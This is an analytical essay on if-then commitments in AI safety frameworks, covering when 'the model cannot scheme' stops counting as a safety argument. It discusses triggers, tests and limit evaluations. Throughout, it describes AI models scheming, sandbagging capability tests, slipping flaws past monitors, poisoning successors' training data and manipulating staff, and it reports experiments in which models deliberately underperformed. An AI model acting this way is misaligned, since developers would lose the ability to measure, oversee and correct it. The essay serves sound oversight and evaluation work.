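# If-Then Commitments and Scheming: Stating in Advance When "The Model Cannot Do It Yet" Stops Counting as a Safety Argument

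## What an if-then commitment is, and why inability arguments expire

An if-then commitment is a promise that an AI developer makes about models it has not built yet. The developer names a capability and the protections it must have in place if a model has that capability, and agrees to delay the model if the protections are not ready. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes such promises as a key part of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies tie capability levels to protections. In its example, the developer brings in stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

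In that example a person misuses the model. Researchers also worry that the model itself might scheme, meaning that it might pursue goals its developers did not intend and hide this from them. Developers have been able to answer that no existing model was capable enough to scheme successfully. That answer holds only while models lack the capability, and AI companies are working hard to build more capable ones. An if-then commitment would let a developer say in advance at what point it will stop giving that answer, and what evidence it will offer instead.

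### What scheming means

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend it to have. These can be any such goals that the system has a reason to conceal. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once threatened its users, which Microsoft did not want, but this was not scheming because the chatbot did it openly. A scheming system would behave well while it expected scrutiny, and would act on its own goals when the risk of detection was low or the gain seemed worth the risk. It would also plan over many steps, and might gather resources or weaken oversight.

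In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment as a strategy that a model might adopt during training. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 account of scheming also concerned a strategy adopted during training. Balesni and colleagues widened the term to include deployed models, which might start to scheme because of something they encounter in use.

Their scenarios include a model that helps with AI research inside a company and poisons its successor's training data without anyone noticing. In another, a model with very dangerous hacking skills deliberately does badly on tests of those skills (known as sandbagging), and the developer wrongly classifies it as medium risk. Both can happen before the public gets access to the model.

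### The argument from inability

A developer can make the case that its model is safe by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The easiest kind to write is an inability argument, which claims that the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes the usual form of this argument.

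A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, first lists the ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out anything on the list. The developer fine-tunes the model, training it further to do these tasks well, and the model still fails. The developer can conclude that the model is safe only if the fine-tuning drew out what the model can do, the red team is roughly as good at finding strategies as the model and its users are, and the model stays incapable for the whole deployment window, the period the developer means to run it.

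For scheming in particular, Balesni and colleagues break the risk into a product:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, given that it will scheme)

A developer can try to show that the first factor is small because the model cannot reason its way to scheming. To scheme, the model would have to realise that someone with opposing goals has power over it. It would then have to decide to wait, evade oversight or change that party's goals, and carry out that decision. Alternatively, the developer can address the third factor by arguing that even if the model schemed and nobody tried to stop it, it would be too weak to do catastrophic damage. Balesni and colleagues call the first argument scheming inability and the second harm inability.

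They also warn that any real numbers put into the formula would very likely be miscalibrated, so it is better used to show what depends on what. Made-up numbers can still show why inability is so convenient. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model can scheme, the product is at most 1 in 100, even if the developer knows nothing about the model's goals. If that chance rises to nearly 1, this limit disappears and the risk depends on the other two factors. The developer cannot learn whether the model will scheme by testing whether it can.

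This convenience is a merit. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment arguments was too immature to support a safety case, and reported that developers were relying primarily on inability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines an inability argument that Google DeepMind published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers had many criticisms, but they praised the clarity of the argument's central claim and noted that it avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly.

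### Why the argument is temporary

The premise about the deployment window limits how long the argument holds, because "the model cannot do this" describes one model with the tools and training it has now. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat a safety case as valid for a limited time. To extend the window, evaluators must assess the system again, much as firms in other industries must renew their safety certificates. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to monitor whether a case still holds and to revoke approval if it does not.

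A model can become able to do more without itself changing, because users wrap it in additional software, known as scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. The next model brings a bigger change. When Balesni and colleagues wrote, the best publicly known AI agents could complete tasks that take a person up to about half an hour, and occasionally much longer ones. That figure is long out of date. Balesni and colleagues expected inability arguments to get harder to make as systems took on more complex tasks and became able to sandbag. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move on to other kinds of argument, first that outside controls would stop a dangerous model and later that the model can be trusted.

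The external review stresses above all that this growth is deliberate. Situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own training, testing or deployment, makes for a better product, as do some of the abilities that underlie stealth and deception. The developer is therefore "actively working to introduce many of the underlying capabilities" that could undermine its own safety case. The reviewers recommend that the safety case itself explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

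### The form of the commitment

Holden Karnofsky worked out the general form of such a clause while a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) states it as follows: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment, development or both until the mitigations are in place.

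His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. According to his footnotes, this person likely has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

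Ideally, evaluators would give such people the model, give a control group everything except the model, and see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment, since it would involve making and releasing weapons. Evaluators instead use laboratory work with harmless substitutes or, more often, sets of questions much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably some way from the tripwire. Because the tests are approximate, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when a model seems to be approaching it.

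Once a model has the tripwire capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it. The developer may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot meet these conditions, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Without that pause, the developer could reach the trigger with its protections unfinished and carry on.

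### Where the idea came from

The idea of an if-then commitment is older than the term. In September 2023, the nonprofit METR, which studies how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that developers adopt such policies. Each developer would state which observations would show that further scaling was unsafe, which protections it relied on, how it would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its word. METR credited much of the content to the researcher Paul Christiano and thanked Karnofsky for help with the framing.

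One of METR's two main examples was bioweapons. The other was a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems in the wild. For such a model, METR wanted very strong information security and, in the longer run, perhaps assurance that the model was aligned. So from the beginning, the scheme included a danger in which the model itself is the actor. Anthropic announced a similar policy the same month, and OpenAI followed in December.

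Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in revised form in *Science* in 2024. The paper called on governments to regulate advanced AI. Until they did, it wanted companies to promptly lay out if-then commitments: specific safety measures they would take if they found specific "red-line capabilities" in their systems. These commitments were to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny.

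Governments took up a version of the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that sixteen companies had signed, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each also agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

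The pledge is looser than Karnofsky's form because it lets companies define a threshold by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model runs, as well as by the model's capabilities. It also doesn't mention scheming, so each company could decide for itself whether to include it. It does end with a demanding standard: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the signatories, by then twenty, had not published the framework they had promised, and so had no published thresholds.

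### Reasons for promising in advance

Karnofsky's first reason for if-then commitments is that people who disagree about timing can still agree on a condition. Someone who expects a model that can advise on weapons next year and someone who never expects one can both accept the same conditional promise. The first thinks it will bring important protections soon, and the second thinks it will require little beyond some testing. METR made a similar case in 2023, provided the tests are accurate enough.

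He also argues that a condition helps developers plan. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire by a certain year can work out what staff and research it will need by then, and the people who design tests know what to detect. Anthropic, for instance, had said that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of protections.

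In a note at the end of the paper, Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Readers can check the logic of his argument about timing without trusting him much, but the evidence for the planning benefit requires more trust because it consists largely of what those two companies wrote about themselves.

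The first reason is weaker for scheming. A sceptic about weapons advice may doubt that models will ever be good enough at it, while a sceptic about scheming may readily accept that future models will be able to scheme and doubt only that they will be inclined to. A capability trigger is no compromise for this second sceptic, who expects models to reach it and the developer then to spend money on a danger that doesn't exist. The planning reason, however, is stronger for scheming. Balesni and colleagues found that many of the assumptions behind their proposed safety arguments had not been confidently satisfied and depended on open research problems. A developer that discovers in the week of a launch that it can no longer argue from inability will not have time to do the missing research.

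### Announcing when inability stops counting

A developer that relies on inability could therefore state in advance which capability will make it stop relying on that argument, and what evidence of safety it will provide from then on. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted to know what would make the case invalid. An if-then commitment would also specify what must replace the case and what happens to the model in the meantime.

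Imagine that a company called Halden has built a model to write code for its own systems. Halden tests the model on 20 practice tasks in which it must slip a flaw past the reviewers, and it succeeds at 1. Halden concludes that the model is too weak to scheme successfully, deploys it, and adds a sentence to its safety policy: "We will reassess as models improve."

A year later the next model manages 9, and Halden reassesses. It may decide that the tasks were unrealistically easy, that its reviewers have improved since, or that it needs a harder test before drawing conclusions. It may be right, but it has kept its promise whatever it decides, because it promised only to reassess.

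Suppose Halden had written this instead: "If a model succeeds at 5 or more of the 20 tasks, we will no longer cite inability as a reason to think it safe. We will keep that model out of our code until we have published results showing that our monitoring catches at least 95 percent of its attempts when a red team makes it try." The score of 9 would then trigger the commitment. Halden could still complain that the tasks are too easy, but it would be asking to change a promise. Anyone who knew the score could tell whether Halden had kept that promise by looking for the published results. Five out of 20 may be the wrong number, but critics would have had a year to say so before the model that reached it existed.

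## Choosing the trigger: which capability should end the reassurance

Halden could put a number in its promise only because it had already picked a capability to measure, the ability to slip a flaw past reviewers. A real developer would have little help making that choice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination of capabilities, and at what level, would let an AI system escape human control. The report lists seven candidates, including deception, situational awareness, evading oversight and the ability to make working copies of itself. These capabilities may also interact in ways nobody yet understands, so a model could cross an agreed threshold without anyone being sure that it had.

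A trigger for scheming has to mark the point where inability stops supporting the safety argument; it doesn't have to predict loss of control. That point depends on which inability the developer claimed. If the developer argued from scheming inability, the trigger should be the ability to form a hidden plan and keep it hidden. An argument from harm inability already allows for hidden plans, so its trigger should be the ability to do serious damage. Either trigger should be set below the level at which a model can recognise the test and fail it on purpose, because a model above that level may be able to keep its score below the trigger.

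### Karnofsky's criteria and candidates

By late 2024 several companies had published triggers with little explanation of how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed five criteria for choosing them. A model with the capability must pose a plausible danger to society if its developer releases it widely without special protections. The danger must be hard to reduce, because if the fix were easy, developers could adopt it as soon as the risk looked possible. The potential damage must be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The description must be clear enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest test of the capability that anyone could practically run. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge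 fairly soon.

He proposed six capabilities that might meet these criteria:

- advising a non-expert on a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the example from his earlier paper;
- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts;
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective;
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services;
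- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself.

None of the six is about deception by the model. "Evasion of oversight" appears only in a closing list of further possibilities, in the same entry as planning and coordination. Karnofsky writes there that such abilities could lead to hard-to-predict risks, especially from rogue AIs, and that existing tests of long research projects partly cover them.

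The sketch puts protection against rogue AI in the "then" half of the commitment, as one of his three examples of protections difficult enough to need advance planning. He suggests that by the time AI can dramatically accelerate AI research, a developer might need a plan for avoiding and detecting power-seeking by misaligned models, ideally one supported by a wide consensus of alignment researchers. A developer that followed the sketch would therefore not have to address scheming until its models could do the work of top researchers or had dramatically sped up that work.

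Karnofsky does not explain why he left deception out, but his criteria suggest a reason. Scheming has a plausible threat model, and he describes the science of preventing it as young. He calls the damage from rogue AI speculative and highly debatable, though potentially extreme. Deception most clearly fails the fourth criterion, since he offers no limit evaluation for evading oversight and it is hard to think of a good one. He also dropped some capabilities when another trigger looked like a good proxy for them. He meant the sketch to provoke discussion, so the omission is only weak evidence that he thought deception mattered less.

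### A government definition that did name deception

A year earlier, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had included the capability Karnofsky left out, "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order, which President Biden signed in October, defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the dangerous tasks they could perform well. It listed this evasion as an example alongside two familiar ones: making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to obtain, and enabling powerful cyberattacks.

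That third example had very little effect. A company developing such a model had to report its training activities, security measures and red-team results to the government, but it did not have to add protections or delay anything. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not on deception. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with a lower threshold for models of biological sequences.

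Anyone with the company's records could check the number of operations, but that number is almost no evidence of whether a model can deceive its overseers. The government had named the capability but had no test for it, so it used computing power as a stand-in in the meantime. A later order rescinded the government's order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2026 successor creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands voluntary, security-focused oversight of them.

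### Direct triggers

A developer can write the trigger directly by naming the abilities that scheming requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this with stealth (a model's ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness. The advantage is that the trigger covers the same abilities a developer claims the model lacks when making an inability argument. A model that has no situational awareness and cannot get past a simple monitor is poorly equipped to scheme, whatever its goals. A direct trigger can also fire while a model is still mediocre at research.

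It is harder to say when a model has these abilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), from November, reports that most frontier systems readily recognise that someone is monitoring them, but only some interfere with the monitor. A review published a month earlier, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found the evidence for situational awareness highly contested and the evidence for strategic deception somewhat better. Some of this disagreement is probably about definitions, and the review calls for precise operational ones. A developer that put "situational awareness" in its trigger without defining it could cite the first paper to argue that its models had the ability long ago, or the second to argue that nobody had shown they did.

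A direct trigger that required only the ability to recognise a test would fire early, probably on most of today's frontier models. Requiring stealth as well would make it fire later, perhaps too late if the model is stealthy enough to hide its skill from the test. That stricter trigger could also miss a model that needs little stealth because nobody checks its work, or because it can win over the people who do. Karnofsky raises this last possibility under persuasion, where he worries that a rogue AI might manipulate a company's employees into getting around the company's safety and security protections.

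### Proxy triggers

A proxy trigger is a different capability that is easier to recognise and that the developer expects to appear at about the same time. The usual choice is the automation of AI research. Karnofsky's version requires AI that can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or that dramatically speeds up progress compared with the pace of 2022 to 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar threshold. A company can partly judge from its own operations whether AI has reached this point. Google DeepMind says it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of acceleration is useful evidence.

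The proxy covers the setting in which scheming might do the most damage, because a model that carries out a company's research may be able to tamper with its successors and with the evidence about its own safety. But a model could scheme there with much less skill than it would need to replace several hundred researchers. To plant a flaw in one training script, for example, it needs only access to the script and a way past the reviewer. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, also treat misalignment as distinct from automated AI research, though they grant that the two overlap.

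Automated research would probably fire too late if it were the only trigger for scheming. A company can be sure that progress has accelerated only after the fact. Anthropic also expects that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be good at manipulating evidence. A developer that waited until then to look for replacement evidence would need the suspected systems' help to produce it.

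An earlier proxy is possible. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists had suggested the year before: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The red line concerns what a company lets its models do, so it could apply long before they can replace a research team. But nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval, such as whether a manager who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes a day has meaningfully approved them.

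### Doubt triggers

A developer can instead stop relying on inability when it can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic has such a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It applies once these systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Google DeepMind's direct trigger is similar. A model meets it by having enough stealth and awareness that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

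A good argument for a doubt trigger is that a developer should stop claiming inability once it is no longer confident that the claim is true, without waiting for proof of the opposite. A doubt trigger can also catch dangers that nobody thought to test for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers acting on doubt in 2025. They announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

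The weakness is that the timing depends on the evaluator, because a nervous one can always imagine some route to disaster and an optimistic one can stay confident for years. Anthropic (2026) gave an example of such a judgement shifting, in a February notice about its earlier research threshold. It had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company had started with a proxy trigger, and doubt about the proxy was now enough to prompt a report.

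A trigger that fires early is easier to accept when it requires little of the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic itself commits to disclosing details of its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices at the sabotage threshold. A company can do that on suspicion alone, but it will be more reluctant to withdraw a profitable model on the same basis. Reaching this threshold also doesn't necessarily end the argument from inability, since Anthropic allows that the first safety case afterward may rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities.

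A direct trigger seems the best of the three if the developer defines the abilities and treats a doubtful result as a positive one. Automated research is still worth keeping as a backup trigger in case the direct tests fail.

### Why deception is harder than weapons advice

For most of his candidate capabilities, Karnofsky asks what would happen if an AI matched some kind of human expert and its developer could copy it and run it for many users. To test whether a model matches experts at weapons advice, he suggests a study in which human experts coach novices through harmless laboratory tasks, so that evaluators can compare the model's coaching with the experts'.

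Scheming has no such expert. Spies and fraudsters deceive people who cannot read their notes, replay the same conversation a thousand times or examine their brains while they talk. A developer can do something like all of these to a model, so a human's success at deception gives little idea of how good a model would have to be to deceive its developer.

Stealth might still be measurable. For software vulnerabilities, Karnofsky has in mind AI that far surpasses the best humans, and he proposes giving the model to vulnerability researchers and seeing how much faster they work. The equivalent for stealth would be to measure how often a model gets past a monitor. That rate falls when the developer improves the monitor, even if the model has lost no skill, so comparing models requires keeping the monitor the same. It also requires better experiments. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations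 broken?* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had criticized many scheming evaluations for relying on anecdote and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

A score also leaves out what the model has access to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the danger depends partly on how critical the systems a model works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing may have opportunities to create new computing resources or copy model weights out of the company, which a customer service chatbot lacks. The same model with the same score could therefore belong above a sensible trigger in one job and below it in another. Access matters for weapons advice too, but the main worry there is that almost any user might get the advice out of the model.

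There are two reasons to include motive in the trigger, but someone would have to detect the motive. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* holds that loss of control emerges only when a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring occur together. Including motive would also satisfy sceptics who doubt only that models will want to scheme. However, Shah and Farquhar think that alignment tests which hold up against a deceptive model, though hugely important, seem very intractable to build. A developer waiting for such a test to come back positive could wait through several generations of models.

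Finally, the model may influence its own result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. A published if-then commitment may well end up in future models' training data and give them much the same information. Sandbagging can also spoil a test of weapons knowledge, but there evaluators can at least try to investigate deception separately. When they test the ability to scheme, the skill they want to measure could also spoil the measurement.

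### Five questions for a developer's text

No trigger avoids all of these problems, but some leave a company much less room to decide afterwards what it meant. Five questions help show how much a company's wording commits it to.

1. Could an outsider tell whether a model has met the trigger? *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a critique by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the company's stealth trigger "notably vague". An outsider needs clear wording, and also needs to see the results.

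2. Does the text name a test and a score? *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier Google DeepMind clause on deceptive alignment 25 percent on one of its criteria, partly because the clause did not explain what would count as ability or inability. With no score in the text, the developer can choose one after seeing how the model did.

3. Is there a safety margin? Models can improve between tests, so a developer should act at a lower score than the one it fears. This is easier to promise than to calculate. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the sixfold scaling buffer it had promised. Any margin will be partly a guess, but if the developer writes the guess down, other people can dispute it.

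4. Does the text state the replacement evidence? "Appropriate mitigations" could mean anything from a new monitor to a memo. If the developer sets the standard only after the trigger has fired, it will already know which standards its model can pass.

5. Who decides, and what happens if the evidence is not ready? *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company has not made clear who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The default matters as well. If the model stays in use while everyone waits for evidence, the developer has little reason to hurry.

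Companies reasonably object to this much precision. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A bad test in a binding policy could delay a harmless model or make a dangerous one look safe. Karnofsky in effect replies that companies don't wait for a consensus before they build larger systems, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to protections. They can publish an educated guess and correct it as they learn. This seems right as long as the company makes its corrections in public and before it has a model that would violate the original commitment.

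### An illustrative commitment

Halden could answer all five questions with the text below. It is an illustration. No company has adopted it, and the numbers are invented.

> This commitment covers every model that can change our training code or monitoring systems. Before we give a model that access, and every three months afterwards, an outside evaluator will run our 200 concealment tasks. We will publish their design, and the evaluator will keep the details secret. In each task, a version of the model that we have trained to try its hardest attempts to slip a flaw past Monitor A, which we will not change between tests. We think a model that succeeded at 60 tasks could sabotage our work without our noticing. If a model succeeds at 20 or more, or if the evaluator cannot rule out that it held back, we will stop citing inability as a reason to think it safe, and we will withhold or withdraw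 its access on the day we learn the result. The evaluator will publish the result within 14 days. Before we grant or restore access, we must publish a safety case showing that our current monitoring catches at least 99 percent of a red team's sabotage attempts before the altered code runs, and the evaluator must confirm that the red team was at least as skilled at sabotage as the model. The safety committee of our board will decide whether the safety case is adequate, and the chief executive cannot overrule it. If we have no adequate safety case after 90 days, we will stop training more capable models until we have one.

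The trigger is direct, includes a clause covering doubt about sandbagging, and applies only to models with dangerous access. Monitor A stays fixed so that a rising score reflects a more skilful model. The safety case uses Halden's current monitoring because that monitoring would have to stop a real attempt.

The commitment is still open to criticism. Nobody knows whether 60 is the dangerous score, and the evaluator, whom Halden presumably pays, has to judge whether the model held back, which is difficult. A model that scores 19 keeps its access for another three months without further evidence, which may be too long if models are improving quickly.

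## Testing whether a model is still below the trigger

A model that scored 19 may lack the ability, but it may also have been unlucky or held back, so the score alone doesn't show that it is safe to leave the model working in Halden's code. Even an accurate score describes the model only on the day of the test, and Halden has to rely on it until the next test.

### Easy tests and when they stop working

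A model that fails an easy test is probably some way below the trigger, as in Karnofsky's weapons example. Passing doesn't settle whether the model has reached the trigger, because a model that answers every written question about growing a pathogen may still be very bad at coaching someone through the work.

Failure on an easy task is reassuring only if a model would have to manage that task before it could do the dangerous one. This is harder to establish for scheming than for weapons. For example, if a developer finds that its model cannot hide a message in its written reasoning, that is reassuring only if a schemer would have to write its plans down, and a model might manage a simple sabotage without writing about it. Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness depend on the same kind of inference.

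In December 2024 Karnofsky thought easy tests were practical for the models of the day, which did badly on them. He warned that as models improved, these tests would stop providing "either reassurance or clear signs of danger". A model that passes them all might be slightly or far above the level they test, and its developer could not tell which. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its earlier research threshold.

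Tests of ordinary software work have run into the same problem. The best-known measure is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it, and runs the model on the task several times. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works, which is usually much less time than the human needs.

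By May 2026 METR was warning that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its set of tasks had too few long ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a trigger at 40 hours could not have told from this estimate whether the model had reached it.

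METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Harder tests are also expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

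### What a limit evaluation for scheming could be

Karnofsky proposed limit evaluations, the hardest tests that are practical to run, for when easy tests stop working. A model that passes one might still lack the dangerous capability, since a controlled test differs from real-world conditions. But the developer would have no practical way left to show this, so it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

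A limit evaluation is useful even if developers rarely run it. Once a developer has described one, staff can design tests that are easier to run and argue, for each test, that any model able to pass the limit evaluation would also pass that test.

In a limit evaluation for evading oversight, a developer could copy its research environment, including real code, its current monitoring and its usual reviewers, and have AI agents do ordinary research there for a month. Testers would first train some of the agents to try as hard as they can, besides doing their research, to get a harmless marker, such as an odd spelling, into a small model's training data and keep it there until the reviewers approve the data. Each of these agents would choose when to act. The reviewers would know that some agents have this goal but not which ones. Honest agents would do the same research, so that the testers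 could measure how often reviewers accuse an innocent one.

If the marker survived in, say, one run out of ten, the developer would have to assume that the model could scheme successfully. If it never survived, that would be much better evidence of inability than failure on a short puzzle, because the agents would have had time, realistic material and a choice of when to act. The developer could also run shorter, simpler tests based on the same design, since an agent that never gets a change past a single reviewer, or contradicts its own cover story within a day, is unlikely to succeed over a full month.

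Reviewers who know they are in a test will probably be more alert than usual, which makes the model's task harder than it would be in real use. This flaw would be hard to remove, but a developer could partly correct for it by setting a low passing mark for the model. The developer could also afford only a few runs, so a clean result would be less reassuring than it sounds.

### What 100 failures prove

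Suppose a model tries 100 times to slip a flaw past a monitor and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is:

(1 − p)^100

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.03. The developer can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's success rate is at most about 3 percent. If the model then gets 10,000 real opportunities, a 3 percent success rate would produce about 300 successes.

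The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 3 percent, and a model that writes code all day could have 10,000 opportunities fairly soon. To lower the bound to one expected success in 10,000 opportunities, the developer would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

A model that succeeds 3 percent of the time fails about 32 times, on average, before its first success. If each failure exposes it, the company will have plenty of warning and the model will never get near 300 attempts. This is a good reason to investigate failures, although a failed attempt at sabotage may look like an ordinary bug.

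On the other hand, the calculation wrongly treats all opportunities as alike. METR reports that on tasks taking a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model could likewise fail at 100 varied concealment tasks but reliably succeed at a kind that nobody included in the test. A scheming model would also choose its opportunities, presumably ones it was good at.

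### What a failure proves if the model may be holding back

The calculation also assumes that the model tried. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 can scheme successfully, so the developer starts with a probability of 0.3 that a given model can. The incapable models always fail the test, and a capable model that tries its best fails 10 percent of the time.

If every model tries, 30 capable models fail along with the 700 incapable ones. A developer whose model has failed can then work out the chance that it is capable anyway:

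30 / (30 + 700) ≈ 4 percent

Now suppose that each capable model has a 50 percent chance of sandbagging. Of the 300, 150 sandbag. The other 150 try, and 15 of them fail, so 165 capable models fail in all:

165 / (165 + 700) ≈ 19 percent

The same failed test now leaves nearly five times as much risk. If every capable model sandbagged, the risk would stay at 30 percent after a failure. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model that fails on purpose can fail 30,000 trials as easily as 100.

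The 50 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for any current model. Researchers have instead studied whether models can sandbag and whether anyone would notice.

### Experiments on sandbagging

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information, and the model gave wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

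The first experiment shows that the model could follow an instruction to fail. The second is closer to scheming because the model inferred that failing would serve its goal, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat. Neither is much evidence of how often a model would sandbag without such an instruction or setup.

The most thorough test of detection is a game that the UK's AI Security Institute played with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. With the password, each of the two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team gave some models odd habits, such as using double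 negatives, to confuse the investigators.

A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes (simple classifiers) to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is fewer than guessing would get on average.

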